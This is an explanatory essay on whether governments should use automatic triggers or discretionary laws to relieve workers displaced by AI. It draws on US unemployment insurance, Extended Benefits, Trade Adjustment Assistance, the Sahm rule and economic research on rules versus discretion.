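# Automatic Triggers or Discretionary Relief for Workers Displaced by AI

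## What separates an automatic trigger from discretionary relief?

Displacement is the loss of a job because the work is no longer needed, not because of the worker's conduct. Governments can set up help for displaced workers in two ways. A legislature can write the terms into law ahead of time and attach a trigger, a rule that starts, changes or ends relief when a named indicator, such as the unemployment rate, crosses a set threshold. Or it can leave relief discretionary, which means nobody gets paid until legislators pass a new law or an official makes a judgement on the case. The United States has used both kinds for more than half a century, and the prospect of job losses from artificial intelligence has reopened the argument over which works better.

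### How unemployment insurance works

Most American relief builds on unemployment insurance, a joint federal and state system that dates from 1935. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026), employers fund it through federal and state payroll taxes, and the states run it and set the benefits. The federal tax, at most $42 per worker a year, mostly funds administration and loans to states that run short. State taxes pay for the benefits, and an employer's rate rises with the amount its former employees have drawn. To qualify, workers must have earned enough over a recent twelve-month period, have lost their job through no fault of their own, and be able to work and looking for a job. Most self-employed and gig workers are not covered, nor are people with little recent work history. Most states replace about half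 of the old wage, up to a ceiling. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026) puts the average payment in fiscal year 2025 at $464 a week and the average claim at 15.4 weeks.

State unemployment insurance usually lasts a maximum of 26 weeks. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* lists sixteen states that give less. The limit is currently 12 weeks in Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee; 14 in Alabama and Georgia; 16 in Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky and Oklahoma; 20 in Missouri and South Carolina; 21 in Idaho; and 24 in Arizona and Montana. Eleven of the sixteen adjust the maximum as the state's labour market changes, so ordinary unemployment insurance already contains small triggers. Arizona has one of the simplest. Its maximum is 26 weeks, or 24 if unemployment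 in the previous calendar quarter was below 5%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

In a recession, more people claim unemployment insurance and payroll tax receipts fall, so the system puts money into the economy without a new law. Economists call a tax or benefit that responds to economic conditions in this way an automatic stabilizer. In *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment*, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers separate "purely automatic" stabilizers from "semiautomatic" ones, which start only when something like the unemployment rate passes a threshold. Regular unemployment insurance is almost entirely of the first kind. Apart from adjustments to how long benefits last, it doesn't depend on any measure of the economy, so a laid-off worker can claim it whatever the unemployment rate is.

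### Three choices that people run together

"Automatic" relief can mean that the law was already in place, that officials apply a formula instead of using their judgement, or that workers need not prove what caused their job loss. A government can choose each of these features independently. Relief is cause-neutral if displaced workers can get it whatever the reason they lost their jobs, and cause-specific if only certain reasons qualify.

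Besides regular unemployment insurance, three American programmes are relevant here. Extended Benefits (EB), a permanent programme created in 1970, adds weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment passes set levels. An emergency extension is a temporary law that lengthens or increases benefits during a downturn. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which began in 1962, served workers officials had certified as displaced by trade.

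| Programme | When the law passes | What has to happen before relief flows | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular unemployment insurance | Before the shock | The worker claims and meets standard rules | No, if the worker was not at fault |
| Extended Benefits | Before the shock | The state's unemployment rate satisfies a formula | No |
| Emergency extension | After the shock has begun | Congress votes | Usually not |
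| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Before the shock | Officials investigate each group's layoff | Yes, it must be trade |

Every programme involves some judgement. A state examiner handling an ordinary claim may have to decide whether somebody quit for a good reason. But that decision concerns one person's conduct, and it does not delay everyone else's payments while officials argue about the economy.

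Congress has passed temporary benefits nine times since 1958, most recently in 2020. One of the 2020 benefits, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, shows that a law passed after the event can also be cause-specific. It went to people whom regular unemployment insurance leaves out, such as gig workers, and claimants needed a specific reason connected with COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026).

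Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) shows why the choices need separating. The statute was in place before most of the layoffs it dealt with, but a group of workers, or a union, firm or state agency on their behalf, first had to file a petition with the Labor Department. The department then investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, a statutory phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). Workers in certified groups could get much more than ordinary unemployment insurance. Those in training could draw weekly income support for up to 130 weeks, including their unemployment benefit. Those aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could get wage insurance, a temporary payment that covered half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Workers whose group was not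 certified got none of this. TAA was therefore both a standing commitment and discretionary relief, and anyone who cites it as evidence against committing in advance has to say which of its features did the harm. The Labor Department has taken no new petitions since July 2022.

### The parts of a trigger

Anyone drafting a trigger has to settle six things: the indicator, the threshold, the area covered, the size of the relief, the rule for ending it, and the source of funding. EB is one worked example. *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, a 2019 chapter by the economist Claudia Sahm, provides another, with an unusually complete trigger. It proposes that the federal government send lump-sum payments early in a recession. The payments would go to people with and without jobs, so the plan is economic stimulus and only incidentally relief for the displaced.

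American triggers mostly use two indicators. The insured unemployment rate counts people claiming unemployment benefit as a share of the jobs covered by the insurance. The total unemployment rate comes from a survey and counts people who are out of work and looking for it as a share of the labour force. EB can use either, but every state must include the insured rate. EB's standard test requires the current rate to reach a set level and also to exceed its own level in earlier years by a set ratio, a condition known as a look-back. Sahm uses the total rate for the whole country and looks only at how far it has risen. Her reason is that the normal level of unemployment drifts over time, so a fixed level that suits one decade may be wrong for another.

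An automatic trigger can fire when the harm it was meant for has not occurred (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it has (a missed alarm). Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, and no setting eliminates both.

An automatic trigger can cover a different area from the one it measures. When the annual unemployment rate in any one Massachusetts metropolitan area exceeds 5.1%, the maximum duration of unemployment benefits rises from 26 weeks to 30 across the state. That condition has been met since April 2025, so Massachusetts is now the only state with a maximum above 26 weeks.

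Sahm's proposal fixes the size of the first year's payments at 0.7% of GDP, roughly what the 2008 tax rebates cost. EB instead scales with the state's regular benefits. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the basic extension is 13 weeks or half of the state's regular maximum, whichever is smaller. Arkansas, which limits regular benefits to 12 weeks, would therefore add only six.

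The two designs also end payments differently. When a state's unemployment no longer meets the EB test, all payments stop at once, including those to people partway through their extra weeks. Sahm's plan would taper payments after the first year, making them only if unemployment has risen by at least 2 points and shrinking them as unemployment falls. If the rate was 5% before the recession, peaked at 10% and has fallen to 9%, the payment would be (9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2), or two thirds, of the first year's amount. Payments would end once the rate is within 2 points of its pre-recession level.

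Federal and state employer taxes each cover half of Extended Benefits (EB) under permanent law. Sahm concedes that her proposed payments would probably not pay for themselves and might require higher taxes or lower transfers in good years, as if the government kept a rainy-day fund for households.

### The Sahm rule

Economists now use the starting condition of Sahm's plan by itself, as a recession signal, and call it the Sahm rule. Sahm, in *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, a monthly series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the exact definition. Write u(t) for the national unemployment rate in month t, and A(t) for its three-month average:

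A(t) = (u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)) / 3

The indicator is the gap between the current average and the lowest of the averages from the previous twelve months:

S(t) = A(t) − min(A(t−1), A(t−2), …, A(t−12))

The rule signals a recession when S(t) is at least 0.50 percentage points. Suppose that unemployment has stood at 4.0% for well over a year and then starts to climb:

| Month | Unemployment rate (%) | Three-month average (%) | Lowest average, previous 12 months (%) | Gap (points) |
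|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.13 | 4.00 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.53 | 4.00 | 0.53 |

The rule is triggered by the figure for month 4, which statisticians don't publish until the start of month 5. The monthly rate was already half a point up in month 3, so averaging delays the trigger by a month, but it also makes a single freak reading less likely to release billions of dollars. Sahm calculated that, on the data policymakers had at the time, the rule would have been triggered within three months, on average, of the start of the six recessions before 2019.

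A statute that adopts the rule has to specify whether it uses the figures available at the time or the revised ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its seasonal adjustments every year, so a reading close to the threshold can later cross it. In *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, Sahm therefore keeps a second series that uses only the figures available in each month. The standard series stood at 0.00 in October 2026, well below the threshold.

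### Triggers that pay and triggers that only advise

A trigger can be self-executing or advisory. Under a self-executing trigger, existing law releases the relief with no further decision, as with EB. An advisory trigger is a threshold at which officials or legislators are urged to act but need not, so it can be met without anyone receiving relief. Sahm allowed for both. She wrote that fully automatic payments might give the false impression that policymakers were doing nothing about a recession. Congress could instead settle the size and delivery of the payments beforehand and vote when the trigger was met. That would keep much of the gain in speed, because preparation also takes time. In 2008 the tax authorities estimated that they needed 60 days to program their systems after Congress had settled the details. However, Congress could still vote against the payments or not hold a vote.

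Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, has had an advisory trigger since 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger*, the programme's trustees issue a funding warning if they project in two consecutive years that general tax revenue will cover more than 45% of spending within a seven-year window. The President must then send Congress a proposal. Congress must consider proposals but need not enact any (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2008). The trustees issued nine warnings between 2007 and 2019. The updated 2020 edition of *Medicare Trigger* reports one presidential proposal and no legislation.

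That is a poor record, but it may not be a fair forecast for displaced workers. Responding to a Medicare warning means cutting a popular programme or finding new revenue for it, while responding to a warning about unemployment would mean handing out money in a slump, which Congress has repeatedly done without a trigger. The Medicare case does show that presidents and legislators can ignore an advisory trigger for years, even one that places a legal duty on the President.

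### Why AI raises the question

Recessions differ in depth, but legislators have seen many of them and can test a rule against decades of unemployment figures. They have much less evidence about displacement by AI. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the research organisation Equitable Growth, describes the scale and scope of future displacement from AI as "highly uncertain". The losses might be small, or slow enough for workers to adjust by retiring or retraining, or they might come quickly. A companion brief, *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, raises the possibility that workers with similar skills lose their jobs in several industries at once, compete for the same openings and need longer than usual to find one. It also warns that losses may concentrate in places where unemployment benefits are low.

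Each of these unknowns affects a term that a drafter must specify. The speed of the losses affects the choice of indicator and threshold, their location affects the area to measure, and their size and permanence affect how much to pay, for how long and from what funds. A legislature that acts now must largely guess at these terms. Waiting would let it base them on evidence, but that evidence will come from people who have already lost their jobs, and in five states a worker laid off today runs out of regular benefits in 12 weeks at most.

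## What are the arguments for committing in advance and for waiting?

Economists have argued since at least the 1940s about whether governments should commit to a response before a slump or choose one when it comes. Most of that work is about recessions and how to shorten them, so it only partly applies to displaced workers.

### The delays in discretionary policy

In a 1948 essay, Milton Friedman proposed that taxes and transfer payments should adjust automatically to the economy under fixed laws, with no discretionary changes on top. He divided the delay in any countermeasure into three lags: the time before anyone recognises the need to act, the time between recognition and action, and the time between action and its effects. Automatic responses have no recognition lag, and their action lag can shrink to the time it takes to process a payment. Under discretion, officials must diagnose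 the slump, legislators must agree on a remedy, and agencies must then print forms and change their procedures. A standing law settles the remedy in advance, so agencies can prepare to deliver it before a slump begins.

Friedman could do little about the third lag. He conceded that it might be so long and variable that automatic deficits would stimulate the economy only after a recovery had begun, making the swings worse. That worry matters less for relief than for stimulus, because a benefit payment helps a laid-off worker pay the rent as soon as it arrives, whatever its later effect on national spending.

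Past emergency extensions give some idea of how long the first two lags last. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014), Congress enacted the 2008 extension seven months after the recession began. It enacted the 1991 extension sixteen months after that recession began and eight months after it ended. One reason for these delays is that nobody knows a recession's start date until months later, and its severity can take several quarters to become clear.

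These figures overstate the gap for many workers, because regular unemployment insurance pays in the meantime. Someone laid off at the start of a recession with 26 weeks of benefits would use them up about a month before an extension passed in the seventh month. Someone with 12 weeks would go without benefits for about four months. Delay therefore does the most harm where regular benefits are short, or where workers need something regular insurance doesn't offer, such as wage insurance.

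### Time inconsistency

Friedman's case for rules depends on how little policymakers know. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that discretion can fail even when policymakers know exactly what their actions will do and share an agreed goal. One of their examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. If people believed that the government would never put up levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once houses stand there, protecting them is the government's best remaining choice. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. The plan to build no levees is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan beforehand but the government will want to abandon it later.

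The argument needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and S social welfare. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on π₂. By the second period x₁ is in the past, and a discretionary government chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that could bind itself in the first period would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁:

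∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The two conditions agree only if the last term is zero, meaning that people's earlier decisions don't respond to later policy or that the change in those decisions doesn't affect welfare. The conditions can disagree even if nobody is greedy or shortsighted. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households.

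*Whether, When and How to Extend Unemployment Benefits* (Mitman and Rabinovich, 2021) examines how a government's ability to commit affects the benefits it should pay. Unemployed workers search less now if they expect generous benefits later. When the later period comes, the government can no longer change how hard they searched and sees only people without an income, so it pays more than it would have promised beforehand. A government that can commit does better by raising benefits further at the start and cutting them sooner. Because workers expect the cut, they keep searching, which makes it cheaper to pay generous benefits while many people are out of work.

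In one simulation, unemployment starts at 4%, benefits replace 45% of wages, and a single wave of job losses pushes unemployment to 11%. A government that committed to its policy in advance raises benefits at once and then lowers them. A government with discretion doesn't change them, because the job losses have not changed how strongly benefits affect job search. In a second simulation, modelled on the COVID-19 recession, unemployment follows much the same path under both governments, but the committed one does better because it pays out more when more people need the money.

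Other models agree that discretion makes benefits too generous, but they differ on what a discretionary government does during a slump. *Government Commitment and Unemployment Insurance Over the Business Cycle* (Pei and Xie, 2016) finds that a government without commitment pays higher benefits on average and ends up with higher unemployment. In that model, the government cuts benefits when productivity falls because they become harder to finance. In *A quantitative theory of time-consistent unemployment insurance* (Pei and Xie, 2021), however, discretion naturally leads to longer benefits in recessions, which is closer to what Congress does.

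Time inconsistency is therefore a reason to commit to the end of relief at least as much as to the start, not a reason to provide more of it. The argument also holds only if searching harder helps people find jobs. Mitman and Rabinovich conclude that benefits should depend more on how easily searchers find work than on the unemployment rate. If a displaced worker's occupation has disappeared, extra searching may achieve little, which weakens the case for ending relief early.

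### What people do before the shock

Legislators may also agree more easily before anyone knows who will lose. If each of 100 workers has a one-in-ten chance of losing their job, all of them have a reason to support insurance. Once ten have lost their jobs, the other ninety would be paying for someone else's loss, and they have enough votes to refuse. This argument holds only while the risk is widely shared or hard to predict. If translators know they are more exposed than plumbers, the plumbers may see a relief bill as a transfer to translators.

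Knowing that support will come also changes how people with jobs behave. McKay and Reis (2021), in *Optimal Automatic Stabilizers*, asked how generous unemployment benefits should be, given their effect on recessions. In their model, households cannot buy private insurance against losing a job or skills. Hiring is costly and firms change prices only occasionally, so a fall in spending reduces employment. When unemployment rises, people who still have jobs save more in case they lose them. That cuts spending and hiring further, which makes them more fearful. Benefits weaken this cycle by making job loss less costly.

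The standard way to set benefits, the Baily–Chetty formula, weighs their value as insurance against the loss of incentive to work. McKay and Reis add a term for economic stability. It multiplies the welfare gained from a stronger labour market by how much benefits strengthen that market, then averages over good times and bad. The term is large if benefits raise employment most when jobs are scarcest.

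When the model is fitted to the American economy, the best unemployment benefit replaces 35% of the old wage if there are no recessions and 56% if there are. The difference in welfare is worth about 0.3% of consumption. If benefits already become more generous in bad times, as American ones do, the best average rate is 50%. The case for extra generosity almost disappears if prices adjust freely, and it is much weaker if the central bank responds more aggressively to inflation. If households can build up savings, the stability gained for a given rise in average unemployment falls by roughly half.

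None of this is direct evidence for a trigger. McKay and Reis study a replacement rate that stays the same in all conditions, and they leave rules that respond to the economy for later research. The recessions in their model are also temporary, so it offers little evidence about work that never returns. The value of knowing about support beforehand still applies, and emergency extensions provide less of that advance knowledge. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, count seven lapses in emergency benefits between 2002 and 2012 and another at the start of 2021.

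Automatic relief may benefit the wider economy only slightly. Iao (2024), in *Assessing the welfare benefits of counter-cyclical unemployment insurance*, simulated a recession with and without a rule that lengthens benefits as unemployment rises. The rule reduced the average welfare loss only from 0.15% to 0.14% of consumption, but for unemployed people the loss fell from 0.24% to 0.15%. About 52% of households gained, but only 10% did when the central bank did not react to the economy at all. Iao compared automatic relief with no extension, not with a late one, so the results don't measure how much is lost by waiting. They suggest that the case for relief depends mainly on how much it helps people who have lost their jobs.

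### The case for waiting

Waiting has value if the government will learn things that change the design of relief, and learn them before many people have gone without help. This is more likely in an unprecedented shock than in an ordinary recession, because early cases would show which workers lose their jobs, how long they stay out of work and what kind of new job they find.

Friedman thought ignorance was a reason to prefer automatic responses, since discretionary action relies even more on diagnosing the economy correctly. But his automatic responses didn't need an indicator, while the drafters of a trigger must choose one in advance. Ignorance about the shock is therefore a much stronger argument against a trigger than against regular unemployment insurance.

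Mitman and Rabinovich show that an automatic trigger can work badly if it uses the wrong indicator. They worked out the best policy to commit to in advance for a simulated pandemic recession, then tried to imitate it with two simple rules. A rule based on the level of unemployment, which many drafters would have picked, raised benefits too little at the start and kept them high for too long. A rule based on the change in unemployment came close to the best policy. But that rule would not suit every shock, because it winds relief down once unemployment stops rising, even if the lost jobs are not coming back.

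Drafters can also choose the wrong remedy. Extra weeks of benefits suit workers who are waiting for employers to start hiring again. Workers whose skills have lost their value may need training or wage insurance instead, and a law that has already committed the money to longer benefits may leave less for either.

Guaranteed help may also give people less reason to retrain or leave an exposed occupation before they lose their jobs. Economists have mostly measured how benefits affect the time people stay unemployed after losing a job, rather than how much they prepare beforehand. Their estimates vary widely. Mitman and Rabinovich assume that a 10% rise in benefits lengthens unemployment by 1.2%, while older American studies cited by Pei and Xie put the figure at 4% to 8%.

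Waiting strengthens the incentive to adapt only if workers believe that help might not come. Congress has repeatedly voted for temporary benefits, so workers have some reason to expect help, much as people on the flood plain expect levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same response in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from rules whose response varies with circumstances. A government would struggle to make the first kind believable after mass layoffs. A trigger is the second kind, and its drafters can at least keep payments low enough that workers still gain by moving to safer work.

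### Does a rule cost nothing until it fires?

Supporters of triggers answer much of this by pointing out that a contingent rule requires no spending until its condition is met, and that legislators can amend the design if it turns out to be wrong. Both points are true, but each is a weaker reply than it seems.

An automatic trigger has a budgetary cost from the day legislators propose it, even though it pays nothing until it fires. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the bill's expected spending, allowing for the chance of a future recession, and compares it with spending under current law, which contains no future emergency extensions. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues call this perhaps the most important political barrier to reform. They argue that the real additional cost is close to zero, because Congress usually extends benefits anyway. In *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment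 insurance* (Dizikes 2022), Gruber blames the scoring method for the absence of automatic triggers. Voters may be readier to agree before the shock, but agreement may not be easier then, because that is when the bill looks most like a new expense.

The rule can also change behaviour before it triggers any relief. If the promise of relief lets workers save less, it may also let them put off retraining, and both effects begin once workers believe the promise.

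A standing programme affects the bargaining over its own replacement. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares mandatory spending, which continues until legislators change it, with discretionary spending, which stops unless they agree again. In the paper, the mandatory programme becomes the status quo, so anyone who prefers it to the proposed change can refuse to agree. A bad trigger could therefore last for years. Making the trigger easier to amend would limit the harm from a mistake, but it would also remove some of the benefit of committing, because workers would have less reason to rely on it. Relief would still arrive faster, since even a rule that Congress could repeal tomorrow pays on time if Congress leaves it alone.

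### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that a government can pass a trigger now or legislate only if the shock comes. It should commit if

p(dL + M) > F + pW

The left side is the expected loss from waiting, where p is the chance of the shock, d is the number of months workers go without relief while legislators act, L is the loss in each of those months, and M is the expected loss from the possibility that legislators never act. The right side is the expected loss from committing, where F is the expected loss from false alarms and W is the loss if the shock comes and the trigger's design fits it worse than a later law would have.

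These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose p is 0.3 over ten years, d is 7 months, as in 2008, L is $2 billion a month, F is $2 billion and W is $6 billion. If there is a 10% chance that legislators never act, and inaction would cost $40 billion, M is $4 billion. Waiting then costs 0.3 × (14 + 4) = $5.4 billion and committing costs 2 + 0.3 × 6 = $3.8 billion, so the government should commit. The table changes one assumption at a time.

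| Assumption changed | Cost of waiting ($bn) | Cost of committing ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 3.8 | Commit |
| Legislators are certain to act (M = 0) | 4.2 | 3.8 | Commit |
| The delay is 16 months, as in 1991 | 10.8 | 3.8 | Commit |
| The delay is 4 months | 3.6 | 3.8 | Wait |
| The chance of the shock is 0.15 | 2.7 | 2.9 | Wait |
| The loss from bad fit is $12 billion | 5.4 | 5.6 | Wait |

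Halving the chance of the shock or doubling the loss from bad fit reverses the answer, but the two are not equally important. Dividing the inequality by p gives

dL + M − W > F/p

The chance of the shock now matters only through the cost of false alarms, so if false alarms cost nothing, it doesn't affect the decision. If W is larger than dL + M, the government should wait even if the shock is certain, because a badly fitting rule would do more harm than the delay. People who disagree about whether to commit often argue about how likely mass displacement is. On this arithmetic, they should spend at least as much time on whether anyone can yet design a rule that would fit it.

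The 7-month delay runs from the start of the recession, and all of it counts if workers need the relief from the first day. If the relief consists of extra weeks of benefits, only the months after regular benefits run out should count. The delay, d, is then about 1 month for a worker with 26 weeks of regular benefits and about 4 months for one with 12. With the other numbers unchanged, the government should wait in both cases.

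A government could also study the problem for a year and then commit, an option the inequality leaves out. If the 30% chance of the shock is spread evenly over the decade, it comes to 3 points a year. The trigger would save $12 billion if the shock came (18 − 6), so going without it for one year has an expected cost of $0.36 billion. Waiting also avoids $0.2 billion of false alarms, which leaves a net cost of $0.16 billion. A better design would pay off over the remaining nine years, when the chance of the shock is 27%, so the study is worthwhile if it reduces W by about $0.6 billion, or a tenth. That is a small improvement to ask for, provided that the study can teach something before the layoffs come and that the government legislates at the end of it.

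### Mixed designs

Legislators can also commit to part of the relief and leave the rest open. Bowen and colleagues find that purely mandatory and purely discretionary budgets are both typically inefficient over time. Adding flexibility to mandatory programmes can fix this, for example by letting legislators mix the two kinds of spending, giving programmes an expiry date, or making spending depend on circumstances, as a trigger does.

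One mixed design has an automatic first stage with discretionary additions. The automatic stage is best suited to payments that would help in almost any shock, such as a few more months of income for people who have run out of benefits. W is small for these payments, and they cover the months when Congress is still working out what has happened. Choices that depend on the kind of shock, such as which occupations to retrain people for, can wait.

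Friedman opposed adding discretionary measures to automatic ones because he expected the additions to arrive late and to destabilise the economy more often. His objection is weaker for relief, since late money still helps someone who has no income. Time inconsistency is a more serious problem for relief. If legislators can always add more, workers will expect them to, and the promised end date for benefits will do less to encourage them to look for work. Legislators could limit this effect by deciding in advance what the additions may cover, for instance training but not further weeks of benefits.

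A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, limits how long a bad design can last. It also means that supporters of the programme, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote. But the law could expire just before the shock, or while people are drawing benefits. Drafters can deal with the second problem by suspending the expiry date while the trigger is on.

Scheduled review lets legislators correct the indicator or the remedy between shocks, when they have new evidence and nobody is waiting for a payment. But because a review is only advisory, legislators can ignore it, as presidents and Congress have largely ignored Medicare's funding warnings. Scheduling the review a year before the programme expires would give legislators who want to keep the programme a reason to act on the findings.

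## How well have the built-in triggers of unemployment insurance worked?

Extended Benefits (EB) has been law since 1970, so its record covers several recessions. The program has seldom switched on, and it has often stopped paying while unemployment was still high. The problem is the terms that Congress and the states chose, since officials have applied the formula almost exactly. In *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023) wrote software that applies the rules, compared its results with each state's actual status in every week from 1976 to 2022, and found mismatches in 52 of about 126,000 cases.

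### How Extended Benefits starts and stops

Every state must use a test based on the insured unemployment rate, averaged over 13 weeks. Let I be the current average, and I₁ and I₂ the averages for the same weeks one and two years earlier. EB starts when

I ≥ 5% and I ≥ 1.2 × (I₁ + I₂) / 2

States can add either or both of two optional tests, one on the insured rate and one on the total rate. The total-rate test has two tiers and uses a seasonally adjusted three-month average. The Congressional Research Service gives these thresholds as of July 2026:

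| Test | Level | Look-back | Extra weeks (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, mandatory | 5% | 120% of the average for the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate, optional | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate, optional, first tier | 6.5% | 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Total rate, optional, second tier | 8% | 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 20 |

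A state that passes several tests pays only the longest extension. Under the total-rate test, payments begin in the third week after the state first qualifies. An Extended Benefits (EB) period must last at least 13 weeks, and once it ends, another cannot begin for 13 weeks. Claimants need at least 20 weeks of full-time work, or the equivalent, in the period that determines their regular benefits. They must also search steadily for work and accept any suitable job within their capabilities.

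In fiscal year 2026, automatic federal spending cuts reduced the federal half of the cost of Extended Benefits (EB) by 5.7%, according to the Department of Labor's *UIPL 07-26*. A state paying EB would have had to cover about 52.9% of the cost or reduce the weekly payments.

Arizona began paying Extended Benefits under the mandatory test on June 14, 2020. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-41* (2020) put the state's insured rate at 6.59% in October, or 690% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. That earlier average must have been about 0.96%, so the look-back required a rate of only 1.15%, far below the test's 5% minimum. By early December the insured rate had fallen to 4.78%, and the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) announced that payments would end on December 12. Total unemployment was still 6.9%, about one and a half times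 its level a year earlier. That would have met the total-rate test, but Arizona had not adopted it.

### A state stuck at 9%

The look-back causes a different problem when unemployment rises and stays high. Suppose a state has adopted the total-rate test, and its unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there. The last two columns show how many extra weeks the state can offer under the permanent rule and under a version that also allows a comparison with three years earlier.

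| Months since the jump | Rate one year earlier | Rate two years earlier | Rate three years earlier | Extra weeks, two-year look-back | Extra weeks, three-year look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 18 | 9% | 5% | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 9% | 9% | 5% | 0 | 20 |
| 42 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0 | 0 |

After two years of 9% unemployment, a state would need a rate of 9.9% to keep its extended benefits. If the rate stays at 9%, a worker who runs out of regular benefits in month 30 gets nothing more, even though jobs are no easier to find than in month 18, when a worker in the same position could draw 20 more weeks.

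The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 04-10, Change 7* (2010) says the look-back exists to limit Extended Benefits (EB) to periods of "high and rising unemployment". It may also have begun as a statistical convenience. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) cites research that traces the version based on the insured unemployment rate mainly to the cost of seasonally adjusting weekly claims for every state. Comparing the same weeks in different years avoids that adjustment.

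By December 2010 the Labor Department expected many states to fail the look-back by early spring, even though their unemployment rates would still be above 6.5%. Congress therefore allowed states to compare current rates with those of three years earlier, at first only until the end of 2011. Each state had to amend its own law to use the longer look-back, and a state that did so after its benefits had stopped had to wait at least 13 weeks to restart them. The Congressional Research Service (2011) counted 33 states that had adopted the longer look-back for the total-rate test.

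Arizona and Washington show how much the choice of look-back mattered. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011-38* (2011), which took effect that October, lists total unemployment of 9.3% in both states, slightly below their rates one and two years earlier. Washington had adopted the three-year look-back and was offering 20 extra weeks of benefits because its rate was 169% of the level three years before. Arizona's was 155%, which would also have been enough, but the state had kept the two-year look-back and its extended benefits had ended in June.

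The longer look-back only postponed the problem. In late 2011, George Wentworth of the National Employment Law Project said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Unemployment benefits 101* that states would now need a four-year look-back to achieve the same effect. By May 2012, Extended Benefits (EB) had ended in 25 states that year, and more than 400,000 people had lost benefits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *230,000 Long-Term Unemployed Lost Jobless Benefits This Week*. One of those states was California, where the unemployment rate was 10.9%.

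Without a look-back, a state whose normal unemployment rate is 7% would pay EB permanently, though Congress meant the programme for recessions. But the test compares the current rate with rates in recent years rather than with the rate before the slump, so in a long slump the baseline eventually consists of the slump's own high rates.

### How seldom and how late it has fired

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues write that the system "rarely actually triggers". In the recession that began in December 2007, national unemployment did not reach the 6.5% threshold until October 2008. Most states started Extended Benefits even later. Of the 34 jurisdictions paying them in October 2011, only Rhode Island, North Carolina and Oregon had been paying them continuously since before 2009.

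Extended Benefits started faster in 2020, when layoffs were sudden and enormous. The program took effect in every state except South Dakota during the year, beginning on May 3 in New Jersey and six weeks later in Arizona. Congress had already passed its own emergency extension on March 27, but the delay did little harm except in states with short regular benefits.

New Jersey was also the last state to stop offering Extended Benefits (EB), in April 2022, and nobody has been able to claim them for unemployment since then. In most of the country, the trigger has stayed off as designed. The highest total unemployment rate in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' table for the three months to April 2026 was Puerto Rico's 6.1%, below the 6.5% threshold. The threshold itself is open to debate, and the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would lower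 it to 5.5%.

### Why states declined the total-rate test

Congress created the total-rate option in 1993 because the insured rate missed so much unemployment. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) found that the option would cover substantially more of the people who run out of regular benefits. But only seven states had adopted it by the end of 1993, and only 11 by 2007.

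The main obstacle was that a state adopting the test takes on half the cost of any extra benefits during a recession, when its unemployment fund is already under strain. By the end of fiscal year 2020, 19 jurisdictions had borrowed a total of $34.1 billion from the federal government to keep paying regular benefits. When Congress temporarily paid the whole cost of EB, after 2009 and again in 2020, many states adopted the test, and most of them dropped it when the federal funding ended. Acosta and colleagues examined 202 changes in states' optional tests between 1981 and 2022 and attributed 85% of them to changes in federal funding.

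The Extended Benefits (EB) program was less automatic than it looked. In many states it paid out only because Congress had first voted to cover the cost, and a trigger should make that kind of vote unnecessary.

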